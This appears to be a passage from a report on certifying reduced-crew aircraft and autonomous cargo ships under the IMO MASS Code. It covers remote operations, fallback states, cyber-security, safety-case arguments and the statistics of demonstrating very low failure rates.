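Special conditions let a regulator write requirements for the specific functions a pilot used to perform, as the CAAC did for propulsion failures, but other regulators didn't help write them and may not accept the result. Existing rules are more widely recognized, but they were written for aircraft with pilots, so an applicant could comply with all of them without anyone checking that a pilot's unwritten duties are still covered.

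### Duties the law gives to the pilot in command

Operating law sets out many of those duties. Under American rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the flight and has final authority over it. The table lists this and other duties that a person or system would have to take over. The suggestions in the last column are illustrative.

| Duty of the pilot in command | American rule | Who or what might take it over |
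|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility and have the final say | 91.3(a) | A remote pilot, or the operating company |
| Depart from the rules in an emergency | 91.3(b) | A remote pilot, or a response approved in advance |
| Explain that departure if the FAA asks | 91.3(c) | The same person or company, using recorded data |
| Decide whether the aircraft is fit to fly | 91.7 | Ground staff, helped by automatic checks |
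| Study the weather, fuel needs and alternatives beforehand | 91.103 | A dispatcher or planning software |
| Watch for other aircraft and avoid them | 91.113 | A detect-and-avoid system |

Engineers can build equipment to perform some of these duties. The Chinese special conditions take this approach to collision avoidance, and they require recorded data that would help explain a decision later. They also require the flight manual to specify a procedure for each situation in which the link fails, which is similar to the pre-approved emergency responses that Blanks and colleagues discuss.

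Responsibility is harder to transfer because the law separates the manufacturer's role from the operator's. The manufacturer builds and tests the aircraft, while the operator has what American law calls operational control, the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. The operator decides when and where to fly, writes procedures and trains people to follow them. If software controls whether a flight diverts, the manufacturer has in effect written one of the operator's procedures.

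If an airline learns today that its aircraft divert too late in storms, it can issue a new procedure and brief its pilots. If diversion is automated, the airline may have to wait for the manufacturer to change the software and for the regulator to approve the change. Blanks and colleagues ask how the safety management systems that regulators require of both companies would handle this situation. They want industry standards to define the boundary between the operator's system and the manufacturer's, including which settings an operator may adjust.

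Licensing rules raise a similar problem. Airline pilots must meet an eyesight standard, which cannot be applied to an aircraft that navigates by satellite and radar. Regulators should not simply drop the requirement, because pilots also use their eyes to spot traffic, judge the weather and see smoke. For each qualification, regulators have to work out which hazards it guards against and then require the automation or the ground crew to deal with them.

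In China, the CAAC gave the EH216-S its type certificate in 2023 and certified its operators in March 2025, but it did not issue training requirements for remote pilots of large unmanned aircraft until May 2026 (EHang, 2026). Before then, trial flights relied on ground crew whom the CAAC had specially authorised.

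## Ships with few or no crew on board

Besides steering, a cargo ship's crew repair pumps, fight fires, handle mooring lines and rescue people from the water. An owner who wants to move them ashore therefore has more duties to account for than an airline that removes a pilot. In other ways the owner's task is easier, because a ship moves slowly and can often stop, and a cargo ship without a crew has nobody on board to protect. Since 1 July 2026, owners and governments have had an international framework for such ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping.

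### Who approves a ship

Each ship needs its own approval from its flag state, the country where the owner registers it, whereas airliners of one design share a type certificate. The main safety treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), lets the flag state delegate surveys and certificates to classification societies, which write technical rules for hulls and machinery, review designs, and inspect ships throughout their working lives. Shipowners pay these societies, which gives each society a commercial reason not to be stricter than its rivals.

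IMO audits classification societies' construction rules for bulk carriers and oil tankers against goals that governments have agreed. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), the rules of all 14 audited societies still complied, though one society had a fault to correct. The audits do not show that a society can judge navigation software.

The flag state also decides how many crew a ship needs, and issues each ship a minimum safe manning document that lists the people required and their qualifications. No international rule sets a minimum number for ships in the way that European rules require two pilots in any commercial jet, so a flag state that accepted the evidence could in principle reduce the number on board to zero.

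Ships also have no general numerical target like aviation's one in a billion. Under the MASS Code, the applicant must show the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", and agrees with the flag state on how to judge it. The Code rules out "intolerable" risk, but defines this only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable.

Without a number, it is unclear what equal safety means for a ship with no crew. Suppose a conventional ship sinks once in 1,000 years of service and ten people die each time. An uncrewed ship could sink ten times as often without killing anyone on board, but it would cause ten times as many oil spills and leave ten times as many wrecks in the way of other ships. The Code covers harm to people, other ships and the environment, but contains no formula for weighing one against another. This is less of a problem for airliners, because those with fewer pilots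 still carry passengers.

### What the Code covers

The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) summarises these as cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The Code excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. SOLAS generally concerns international voyages, so a vessel that trades along one country's coast is not covered unless its government chooses to apply the Code. This excludes several of the ships with the most experience of autonomous operation.

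The Code applies to a highly automated ship only if the technology replaces or supplements what the crew would do in running the ship. It then applies to each such function separately, even if other people are still on board. For example, it could cover engine monitoring on a fully crewed ship if someone ashore did that job.

The Code is not mandatory, and its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". A flag state can therefore approve an uncrewed ship without following the Code, but the ship must still comply with SOLAS and the collision regulations.

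Much of the Code describes results and leaves the choice of equipment open. In the fire chapter, for instance, the goal is that fire-safety systems work. One functional requirement under that goal is a means to detect, confirm and locate a fire, and one expected performance under that requirement is that detection and confirmation should be independent of each other. A designer might use a heat sensor to detect a fire and a camera to confirm it. This structure allows for new technology, but two flag states could accept quite different equipment as meeting the same goal.

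### From a concept to a certificate

The applicant starts with a concept of operations, a document that describes the ship, its routes, its equipment and the people involved. This document includes an operational envelope, which sets out what the whole ship can and cannot do. Each autonomous system also has its own operational design domain. The distinction matters because a system can leave its domain while the ship remains safe.

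| State | Meaning | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | The ship is within its envelope | Cameras, radar and data link all work |
| Degraded state | A system has left its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | Fog blinds the cameras, so the ship slows down and uses radar |
| Fallback state | The ship has left its envelope and entered a state that its designers chose in advance | The radar fails too, so the ship stops and holds its position |
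| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state | The thrusters fail, and the ship drifts towards a busy channel |

If the fallback state doesn't hold, the operator activates a contingency plan, such as calling a tug.

The approval process has five steps, which may overlap:

1. The applicant submits the concept, a first design and a high-level risk assessment.
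2. The flag state reviews a full risk assessment, a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines, a list of the rules the ship would not follow literally, and a test plan.
3. The applicant tests the systems in simulation, separately and then together on the ship.
4. The flag state gives final approval and issues the certificates.
5. The ship operates under agreed conditions, and the applicant repeats the relevant part of the risk assessment whenever something important changes.

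The risk assessment must consider "systemic" failures, which can arise from unforeseen interactions between parts as well as from a fault in one part. The Code lists the STPA handbook among the suitable methods, which gives STPA more recognition than the FAA's guidance had by 2024. However, the Code does not explain how a flag state can recognise a poor analysis.

During the third step, the flag state may issue a provisional certificate, which lets the ship start work in a set area for a set period. The operator should add protection during the tests, such as a different mode of operation from the final one. A shipping company can gather evidence while the ship is in service, with a crew on board to step in, whereas an airline cannot normally carry passengers on an aircraft type that is still awaiting certification.

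### Remote operations centres

A remote operations centre is a place away from a ship where people can operate some or all of the ship's functions. The centre needs a separate certificate and manning document for each ship it operates. If it operates several ships, it also needs a plan for sharing out the watches, which each ship's flag state must approve.

It must never be possible to control the ship from two places at once, and both the centre and the ship must show who has control. Failure of the centre should not put the ship in an unsafe state. Remote operators need training in remote work and qualifications at least equal to those required of seafarers for the same duties.

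The Code sets no limit on how many ships one operator may supervise, and the research on aircraft does not provide one either. The Code does give the example of a centre approved for one ship, where adding a second may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval. The number matters commercially because staffing a post day and night takes four or five people working ordinary hours ashore, so moving the watch of a single ship to land may save little money.

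In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes a Norwegian-backed project that would let one remote crew watch several ships. In normal conditions, the screens show only the most critical information. When a ship has a problem, the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at once, another remote crew takes over some of them. As with a ground pilot shared among flights, this works only if the second crew is free when one storm hits several ships.

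### The master and human oversight

Every ship must have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, in every mode of operation. The master may be ashore, and different masters may take charge during a voyage, but only one at a time.

If there are crew or other people on board, however, the master should be there too. An owner who cuts a crew from twenty to two still needs a master on board, and can move that job ashore only when no one is left on the ship. Taken literally, the provision is also a problem when an uncrewed ship rescues people, because they would be on board without a master. The Code expects such a ship to be able to accommodate the people it picks up and to put them in touch with the remote centre.

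The Code's provisions on oversight resemble aviation's reliance on the pilot. Under the Code, crew and remote operators should always be ready to take over from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task". No trial could demonstrate that an operator meets this standard, and a remote operator cannot take over at all while the link is down. The Code deals with loss of the link through fallback states, but a ship's safety argument should not assume that operators will meet the standard.

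Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, says this oversight contradicts the Code's definition of "autonomous", which refers to equipment that determines its actions without human intervention. The two seem compatible, since a system can make its own decisions while a person can still overrule it. But Friedman is right that the Code largely rules out ships that nobody supervises. Friedman, working from the draft, also read the manning provisions as requiring people on board, but the adopted text lets a flag state assign a position to a remote operator instead.

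### What governments left unsettled

Committee members disagreed about whether a remote centre could count as part of the ship's bridge. If it could, existing rules on watchkeeping might apply to people ashore. One delegation objected that nobody had enough experience of these centres to decide, and wanted to wait for operational evidence. The working group kept the provision but worded it as something each flag state "may" consider. Flag states could therefore differ on whether the same watch is acceptable.

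Governments also disagreed about who should authorise test voyages, and some delegates asked whether the flag state or the coastal state whose waters the ship would use should issue provisional certificates. The adopted text assigns this to "the Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state. One government restated its right to control the entry of autonomous ships into its waters and raised the possibility of strict liability for the more autonomous ones. A flag state's certificate may therefore not be enough to get a ship into port.

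The Cook Islands also asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Several speakers objected that poorer countries may lack the expertise to oversee ships with few or no crew. This is a problem for safety as well as fairness, because the Code leaves so much to the flag state's judgement.

IMO plans an "experience-building phase" in which governments and companies report how the Code works in practice. The working group ran out of time to design it, so the Code took effect before anyone had agreed what data to collect. The committee will return to the subject in December 2026.

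IMO (2026) expects to adopt a mandatory version of the MASS Code by July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this unrealistic and proposed 2036. The earlier timetable supports their caution. *Slow Steaming to a Mandatory International MASS Code* (Cain and Orford, 2022) reported a plan for a binding code in January 2028. That date was five years and seven months away in May 2022, and the new date was just as far away in May 2026. *IMO MSC 111* (2026), a summary by the Norwegian classification society DNV, adds that IMO need not complete the experience-building phase before it adopts the mandatory code, so the rules could become binding before the evidence meant to inform them is available.

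### The Yara Birkeland

The *Yara Birkeland* is an 80-metre electric container ship that carries fertiliser in southern Norway. According to The News International's *First electric autonomous cargo ship launched in Norway*, it can carry 120 containers, and its route from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik is about a dozen kilometres long. The fertiliser company Yara owns it, and the technology company Kongsberg developed its autonomous systems. The plan was to operate the ship first with a crew, then remotely, and finally autonomously.

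| Date of plan | First operations | Autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | Second half of 2018 | From 2020 |
| Later in 2017 | Early 2019 | 2020 |
| By early 2020 | 2020 | 2022 |
| 2021 | Two-year test period begins | Certification after the tests |

Kongsberg first revised its plans within months of the original announcement. The next revision came when the companies paused the project during the coronavirus pandemic (Maritime Business World, 2020). By then the hull was afloat in Romania but had no control or navigation systems. When the finished ship appeared in 2021, Kongsberg expected two years of tests before certification.

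The crew has shrunk more slowly than planned. It started at five and was three by about 2024, according to Kongsberg, which expected it to fall to two when the technician moved ashore. People stayed on the bridge at all times because the law required it. An operator at a centre in Horten monitored the ship and two others, sent out engineers when something broke, and could take remote control if necessary.

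Engineering was the first job to move ashore. In a 2024 trial, one chief engineer ashore took over the systems of three vessels, the *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges owned by the Norwegian grocery group ASKO, the *Marit* and the *Therese*. DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority oversaw the tests, and Kongsberg expected full approval later that year. Starting with this job makes sense because a chief engineer already spends much of the day watching automated systems, and on a short coastal route a repair team is never far away. The trial is weaker evidence about moving the bridge lookout's job ashore, because a lookout's mistake can cause a collision within minutes.

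As of early October 2026, neither company appears to have announced that the ship has begun regular service without a crew. Two years after the ship's christening, Yara quoted a manager as saying "We are not finished". The delay does not mean the ship is unsafe, but it shows how long approval can take even on a short, familiar route, with an electric ship, a supportive government and an experienced classification society.

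### Other ships in service

Similarly, the *Marit* can cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but Krogness reports that two people were still on board in 2026 while it awaited final approval. Krogness also describes the *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed with nobody on board. It is much smaller than the offshore ships it replaces and needs 75% fewer crew. Because it is a small survey vessel, it is outside the Code's normal scope and is a limited precedent for a cargo ship.

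In China, the 300-container *Zhi Fei* has carried goods between ports near Qingdao since 2022. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ship Completes First Autonomous Docking and Cargo Handling* (2026) reports that the ship docked itself for the first time in February 2026, using suction pads on the quay instead of ropes. Its operator claims that it has 30% fewer crew than a conventional ship and an 80% lower risk of human error, but the article does not explain how the 80% figure was measured. The ship made 353 voyages in 2025. Even if none had an accident, the true accident rate with a crew on board to prevent accidents could be as high as one in 118 voyages, at 95% confidence.

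Japan told IMO about a larger programme, MEGURI 2040, whose second stage uses four ships and two remote centres. Such a programme could provide better evidence on remote supervision than a single ship, particularly if it publishes how often operators had to step in.

### Lookout and good seamanship

The international collision regulations (COLREG) require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight, hearing and any other suitable means. Cameras, microphones and radar can gather much of the same information, but the Code does not settle whether they legally satisfy a rule written for human senses. It calls for continuous monitoring and adequate "situational awareness" and requires compliance with COLREG, but because it is not mandatory, it cannot change what COLREG means. A court could find that a ship had no proper lookout even though the flag state had accepted its cameras.

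In practice, a remote operator may have too little time to prevent a collision. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres a minute. If its cameras recognise an unlit fishing boat at 1,000 metres, it will reach the boat in about two minutes and 40 seconds. An operator who needs one minute to study the pictures and decide has 630 metres left in which to turn or stop the ship. Depending on the ship's size, that may not be enough, so the system would have to act before the operator had confirmed the sighting.

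Good seamanship is harder to automate than keeping a lookout. Under COLREG, the owner, master and crew are responsible if they neglect a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen requires, and a ship may depart from the normal rules to avoid immediate danger. A vessel that must give way has to act early and make a substantial change, but the regulations give no figures for "early" or "substantial", so a designer has to choose the distances and angles. The designer also has to decide what the ship does when another vessel breaks the rules.

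Seamanship also makes a ship predictable to others. Teknisk Ukeblad's *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* describes a Norwegian study of written answers from 1,009 captains and mates. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves over four metres if it did not take the bad-weather route a human crew would choose. Designers could use such answers to write test scenarios, because these officers know what they expect other ships to do. However, the officers have jobs at stake, and the article does not report how common each worry was.

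### Fire and breakdown with nobody on board

On a conventional ship, the crew investigate when a fire alarm sounds, and some can fight the fire with hoses while others cool the neighbouring compartments. The Code replaces this with remote systems that detect, confirm and locate the fire, control the extinguishing equipment, and track smoke and nearby temperatures. A fire in one compartment should not cause the operator to lose control of the ship. If the compartment contains control equipment, the ship must remain under control or enter a fallback state.

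If a fire breaks out on a ship with no one on board, the operator can flood the compartment with extinguishing gas at once, without waiting for people to get out. The operator first has to be certain that no maintenance worker or stowaway is inside. Many gas systems hold only enough for one attempt, and if the fire starts again, there is no crew to go in with a hose.

Breakdowns are likely to be more common than fires. Officers in the Norwegian study asked who would do all the maintenance and how an autonomous ship would cope with a total loss of power. The Code calls for back-up machinery, fault detection, and qualified people, on board or remote, to fix problems. Someone ashore can restart a pump or switch to a spare but cannot replace a burst pipe.

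Sailing without engineers is riskier on longer voyages. If a vital system fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance of failure is 0.01% on a one-hour coastal trip and about 6% on a 25-day ocean crossing. A repair team can also meet the coastal ship at the quay the same day. Electric propulsion helps because it has fewer moving parts than a diesel engine, but today's batteries cannot power a large cargo ship across an ocean. The *Yara Birkeland*, an electric coastal ship, is therefore weak evidence for removing engineers from long-distance ships.

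An airliner's automation must work without a pause, but only for the hours until it lands. A ship can often pause, but it may have to operate without help for days. If it loses its engines 600 nautical miles from the nearest tug, a tug travelling at 12 knots will take 50 hours to arrive. SOLAS generally requires a cargo ship to have 18 hours of emergency power, and the Code refers to the SOLAS periods instead of setting longer ones. After 18 hours, the ship could lose its lights, sensors and data link. If it drifted at one knot, it would be 50 nautical miles away by the time the tug reached its last known position. An uncrewed ship would need much more emergency power, or a route that stays close to help.

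Rescuing others is another duty that is hard to perform from shore. Under the Code, the master must have a plan for helping people in distress, and the rescue equipment must be safe to use without a crew. A ladder or a net is no help to a survivor who cannot climb, such as someone who is unconscious.

### Lost contact and fallback states

The link between ship and shore should keep its full capacity after any single failure. When capacity falls, the link should send the most important data first. If the connection becomes too poor for safe operation, the ship enters a fallback state. It might stop, hold its position, anchor or continue slowly to a waiting area.

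None of these fallback states is safe everywhere. A stopped ship can block a busy channel. Holding position requires power and working thrusters, which the ship may have just lost. Anchoring works only in shallow water and could damage a cable or pipeline. Under the Code, a ship should therefore have more than one independent fallback state where the risk justifies it, and the ship has to choose the right one without help.

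Some delegations thought the Code should cover communications more fully. They wanted an analysis of network capacity and an oversight system like the one for maritime distress calls. Their concern is well founded for large fleets, because a network that can carry live video from three ships may not be able to carry it from three hundred.

### Cyber-security

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) has two requirements on cyber resilience, UR E26 for the ship and UR E27 for the systems and equipment on board. The Code cites both in a footnote to its provision on protecting data sent between ship and shore. That provision requires commands to come from authorised, authenticated sources. A remote centre is neither a ship nor shipboard equipment, so its protection depends more on other provisions of the Code, which extend the existing international security rules for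 ships and ports to the centre and its staff.

If an intruder gets into the centre, the operator must be able to detect the breach and shut down the centre's communications and control through a separate mechanism. The ship then enters a fallback state or is controlled from elsewhere, possibly from on board. Contact resumes only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure.

This protects the ship from false commands, but an attacker who cannot steer the ship might still be able to stop it by triggering the security response, perhaps in a narrow channel. An attack on a shared centre could stop a whole fleet. Designers cannot reliably estimate how often attacks will happen, so they have to show that the fallback state is safe even at the worst moment of the voyage. Friedman criticises the Code for concentrating on risks to autonomous ships and neglecting the risks these ships create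 for others, such as interference with a coastal state's communications.

An attacker can also mislead the ship from outside by sending false messages over the automatic identification system, which ships use to broadcast their identity and position. These messages can make a vessel appear where there is none. IMO has approved an alternative that can authenticate messages, for use from January 2028, but carrying it will be voluntary. An autonomous ship will therefore still meet vessels whose broadcasts it cannot verify, and it will need radar or cameras to check those broadcasts.

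IMO has also agreed a plan for a separate Maritime Cyber Code, with a working group due to meet in 2027. DNV reports that this code, too, will be non-mandatory.

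## Writing and judging the safety case

A regulator asked to approve a smaller crew receives task inventories, hazard analyses, simulator trials and failure rates, and has to decide whether together they show an equivalent level of safety. No existing standard explains how to combine them for this purpose. A safety case is a way to combine them openly. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

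### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the aircraft detects a false position within one minute". Evidence includes test results, analyses and service records. The argument explains why the evidence justifies the claim. Because a large claim usually depends on several smaller ones, a safety case forms a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Engineers often draw the tree in Claims-Argument-Evidence notation or Goal Structuring Notation.

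Alves and colleagues give a small example in which the top claim is that a piece of software is correct. Test results and a description of how the testers chose the tests support a subclaim that the software was adequately tested. The top claim also needs a record showing that the installed version is the one the testers used. If that record were missing, a reader could easily overlook the gap in a stack of reports, but a diagram would show a branch with nothing under it.

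Alves and colleagues also separate steps that rest on evidence from steps that combine subclaims. A reviewer judges whether the evidence for a subclaim is weighty enough to cross some threshold. Combining subclaims is a matter of logic, and they want the subclaims to guarantee the claim above them, whereas many practitioners would accept subclaims that strongly suggest it. They want the whole case to be "indefeasible", which means that nobody can think of new information that would overturn it. A fact that would overturn a step is called a defeater. In the software example, one would be that the test computer had more memory than the aircraft's computer.

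### Compared with following a standard

A standard such as DO-178C prescribes a list of activities, and the applicant shows that it has completed them. Alves and colleagues point out that such a standard also depends on an argument, which the committee behind it did not write down. That makes it hard to tell which activities matter. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway find it unclear even what it would mean for such a standard to "work".

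The same problem exists outside aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronics in industry, still could not agree on what complying with it showed about a system's dependability.

With a standard, however, both sides know in advance what the applicant has to deliver, and the result depends less on who reviews it. A safety case can cover an operation that no committee foresaw, but it takes more skill to judge, and a fluent author can make weak evidence look adequate. For a reduced-crew aircraft, it is probably sensible to combine the two. The applicant would cite compliance with DO-178C as evidence for the conventional software and argue explicitly for the safety of everything the standard doesn't cover, including learned functions and the division of work between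 pilot and machine. Alves and colleagues suggest writing future editions of the standards as templates for assurance cases, which would set out the argument that the current editions leave unwritten.

### Intent, correctness and innocuity

In property-based assurance, the applicant shows that the product has certain properties, whatever methods its developers used. Alves and colleagues apply this idea to their monitor, which continuously checks whether an aircraft is within a model of safe flight. Their top claim is that the aircraft is safe as long as it stays within the model. The case then has to show that few good flights violate the model and that every dangerous departure from normal flight violates some part of it. Recorded flights can provide evidence for the first point. The second is much harder to show, because a model with rules for altitude, speed and fuel might have none for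 a pilot who diverts to a closed airport.

The "overarching properties" are an attempt to find a small set of properties that is enough to approve any aircraft system, software or electronic hardware. The work began at an FAA workshop in December 2015. Holloway (2019) sets out the three resulting properties in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*. The last column of the table applies them to a system that detects an incapacitated pilot.

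| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the product's behaviour is correct and complete, compared with what the stakeholders want, including what safety and the regulations require | The description covers subtle incapacitation as well as sudden collapse |
| Correctness | The product behaves as described in all foreseeable operating conditions | The system works at night and when the pilot wears sunglasses |
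| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the description doesn't require has no effect that would compromise the safety assessment | An unused recording feature cannot delay the alarm |

Alves and colleagues, writing while the Overarching Properties were being developed, expected them to let applicants submit an assurance case in place of a prescribed list of activities. The working group first tried to write criteria for deciding whether a product has the properties. Case studies in 2018 exposed deficiencies in those criteria, so the group turned to explicit arguments instead. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to these arguments. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown that the three properties are sufficient, and his document is not official guidance.

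*From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, lists more than a dozen case studies, including one on a neural network that monitors the health of a battery in an aircraft's back-up power supply. The researchers could establish innocuity, but the data did not represent real operation well enough to fully establish intent and correctness. A harmless battery monitor may still be worth having even if its accuracy is uncertain. Innocuity alone is worth little in a system that replaces a crew member's watchfulness, because the main danger is that the system will fail to give a warning when one is needed.

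The properties also require an applicant only to state, not to justify, that the stakeholders know enough to express the behaviour they want. This is reasonable for a fuel pump, but the omission matters a great deal for smaller crews because much of a co-pilot's work has never been written down. A product could therefore have all three properties when judged against a list of wanted behaviour that leaves out important items.

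### An argument for one pilot in cruise

Suppose a manufacturer claims that one pilot can fly the cruise segment as safely as two. It must first define the terms of that claim. The segment here is the 150-minute one from the European study, and "as safely" requires a baseline for comparison. Lee and colleagues observe that developers of AI systems often argue that a system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever formally certified those. A two-pilot crew is a baseline of this kind, since no certification has ever covered its error rate in cruise.

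The table divides the claim into nine subclaims. The ratings are judgements of the evidence published by late 2026. "Weak" means relevant evidence exists but has serious gaps, and "empty" means there is no relevant evidence a reviewer could rely on.

| Subclaim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The safety of two-pilot cruise is known | Rates of errors and incidents, including during controlled rest | Weak: accidents are on record, but not the errors a second pilot caught |
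| Somebody or something does each of the resting pilot's tasks | An inventory based on many pilots and flights | Weak: one corporate pilot's account and 25 cruise scenarios |
| The analysis has found the important hazards | A hazard analysis of the whole operation, with independent review | Weak: the scenarios lack probabilities, and the published STPA exercise covers one task |
| The equipment keeps the aircraft safe in undisturbed cruise | Failure analysis and service records | Supported for existing equipment |
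| The lone pilot stays alert | Night trials of full segments, with two-pilot crews for comparison | Weak, and unfavourable: four of five captains reported high fatigue |
| Something replaces cross-checking | Trials of equipment that challenges a wrong decision | Empty |
| The aircraft detects incapacitation | Detection and false-alarm rates for each kind | Weak for sudden collapse, empty for subtle cases |
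| The resting pilot can take over in time | Trials with pilots woken from deep sleep to face a confusing failure | Weak: a few crews, with light sleep or none |
| An attacker cannot defeat these protections | A linked security case | Weak: methods exist, but manufacturers have published few details |

The top claim depends on all nine subclaims, so it is unproven if even one branch is empty. Doubt accumulates even in a case without gaps. A reviewer who was 95% confident in each subclaim and treated them as independent would be only 63% confident that all nine were true (0.95⁹ ≈ 0.63).

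A manufacturer could reply that a comparison allows trade-offs, and that an automatic descent after a loss of cabin pressure might save more lives than are lost because cross-checks are missing. This argument is legitimate, but it needs rates for both effects, and the first row of the table shows that half of the comparison is missing. The manufacturer might also count the benefit of landing with better-rested pilots, but it would then have to widen the claim from the cruise segment to the whole flight and include the flights on which something interrupts the planned sleep.

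### How a reviewer attacks the case

The branch with the best rating rests on an unstated assumption that autopilots' excellent record in cruise will hold with only one pilot. That record comes from flights with two pilots watching. If a pilot notices a drifting altitude and corrects it, the fault may never appear in the accident statistics. A reviewer would therefore ask for a list of all known autopilot faults, including those the crew caught, and an estimate of how many a lone pilot would have missed.

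The same evidence can also appear more than once under different names. A manufacturer might support the subclaim about the resting pilot with timings from a simulator trial, questionnaires from its participants and an expert report that summarises both. All three come from the same few crews and share any flaw in the trial, such as the participants' advance knowledge in the A350 experiment. If a trial like this has a 10% chance of being misleading, the chance that two independent trials are both misleading is only 1%, but for two accounts of the same trial it is still 10%.

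The most serious flaw in a safety case may be counting the same person as the back-up in several places. Suppose a navigation fault becomes dangerous only if the lone pilot misses an alert, fails to notice the wrong position and fails to call the other pilot. If each failure has a probability of 1% and the three are independent, the probability of all three is one in a million. But a pilot who has dozed off will fail at all three. If the pilot is asleep for 1% of the segment, the probability is at least one in a hundred, 10,000 times higher.

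A reviewer can cross out the lone pilot everywhere in the case and see which hazards still have a protection, then do the same for the resting pilot. For a loss of cabin pressure, the reviewer has to cross out both pilots, which leaves an automatic descent as the only protection. The case may also rely on the resting pilot both to fight a cabin fire and to help in the cockpit during the same emergency.

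No reviewer can list every defeater. Alves and colleagues would accept a catch-all subclaim, which no evidence can support, for hazards that nobody has thought of. They admit that this leaves an ugly gap in the case, but they prefer a visible gap to a pretence of completeness. They would still rather the applicant improve the system or the case until no unknowns remain. That seems optimistic when the operation depends on a tired person.

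### Three billion hours without a failure

An applicant might hope to avoid much of this argument by testing the complete system for long enough. If catastrophes occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, the test has to last so long that a system exactly at that limit would have had only a 5% chance of passing:

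e^(−t ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) × 1,000,000,000 ≈ 3 billion hours

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete the required 3 billion hours. A single catastrophe during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, even if it happened by chance.

Two papers from the early 1990s showed how hard this result is to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion, a limit ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. With 10,000 copies running continuously, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

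They also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated how long it would take to expose the last fault that had to be removed. The estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, because frequent faults show up early and leave the ones that take longest to find.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). The observer can therefore give only even odds that the system will run for another t₀ hours without failure.

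A developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next product will succeed. On similar assumptions, if a method has produced n products and all were successful, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is one in twelve. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably too favourable, because a new product is never quite like the old ones.

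Computers have since become fast enough to run huge numbers of simulated tests. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini welcomed this but warned that confidence in the results then depends on the simulator and on the program that decides whether each result is right. Faster computers also don't shorten tests with real pilots, which must run in real time.

### Ways to need fewer hours

One reply is to start with a well-founded belief that the software has no faults at all. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, writes the chance of surviving n hours without failure as

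P(survive n hours) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)ⁿ

where p is the probability that the software is free of faults, and q is the probability per hour that it fails if it does have one. The second term shrinks as the hours add up, but the first does not. Careful scrutiny of the requirements, design and code can therefore support a prediction over any length of time, which testing alone cannot.

Nobody knows q. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Rushby credits to researchers at City University in London, therefore uses the assumption about q that gives the worst prediction. The worst case is software that fails just rarely enough to have survived so far. The table shows the results if p is 90%.

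| Further flying | Chance of no failure, with no prior knowledge | Chance of no failure, with p = 90% and the worst assumption about q |
|---|---|---|
| As much as so far | 50% | About 97% |
| Nine times as much as so far | 10% | About 93% |

The improvement is large, but it depends on the 90% confidence figure, which is a judgement. Rushby notes that if a regulator approved ten aircraft types at that level of confidence, one could be expected to contain faults. Better data would help, but in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

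The method also suits some branches of the cruise case much better than others. Engineers may reasonably hope that a small, simple program has no faults, but they cannot expect a pilot on duty at four in the morning to make no mistakes. Learned functions fall in between, and learning assurance would have to justify any confidence that they are free of faults.

Another reply is to split the claim into parts that are easier to measure. Data on how often pilots collapse already set a limit of about one failure in 450 cases for detection and takeover, and about 1,350 trials with no failures would show with 95% confidence that a system meets this limit. Running that many trials would be a large task but a possible one. This approach depends on the trials resembling real collapses, which volunteers can only act out, and on whatever disables one pilot leaving the other unharmed.

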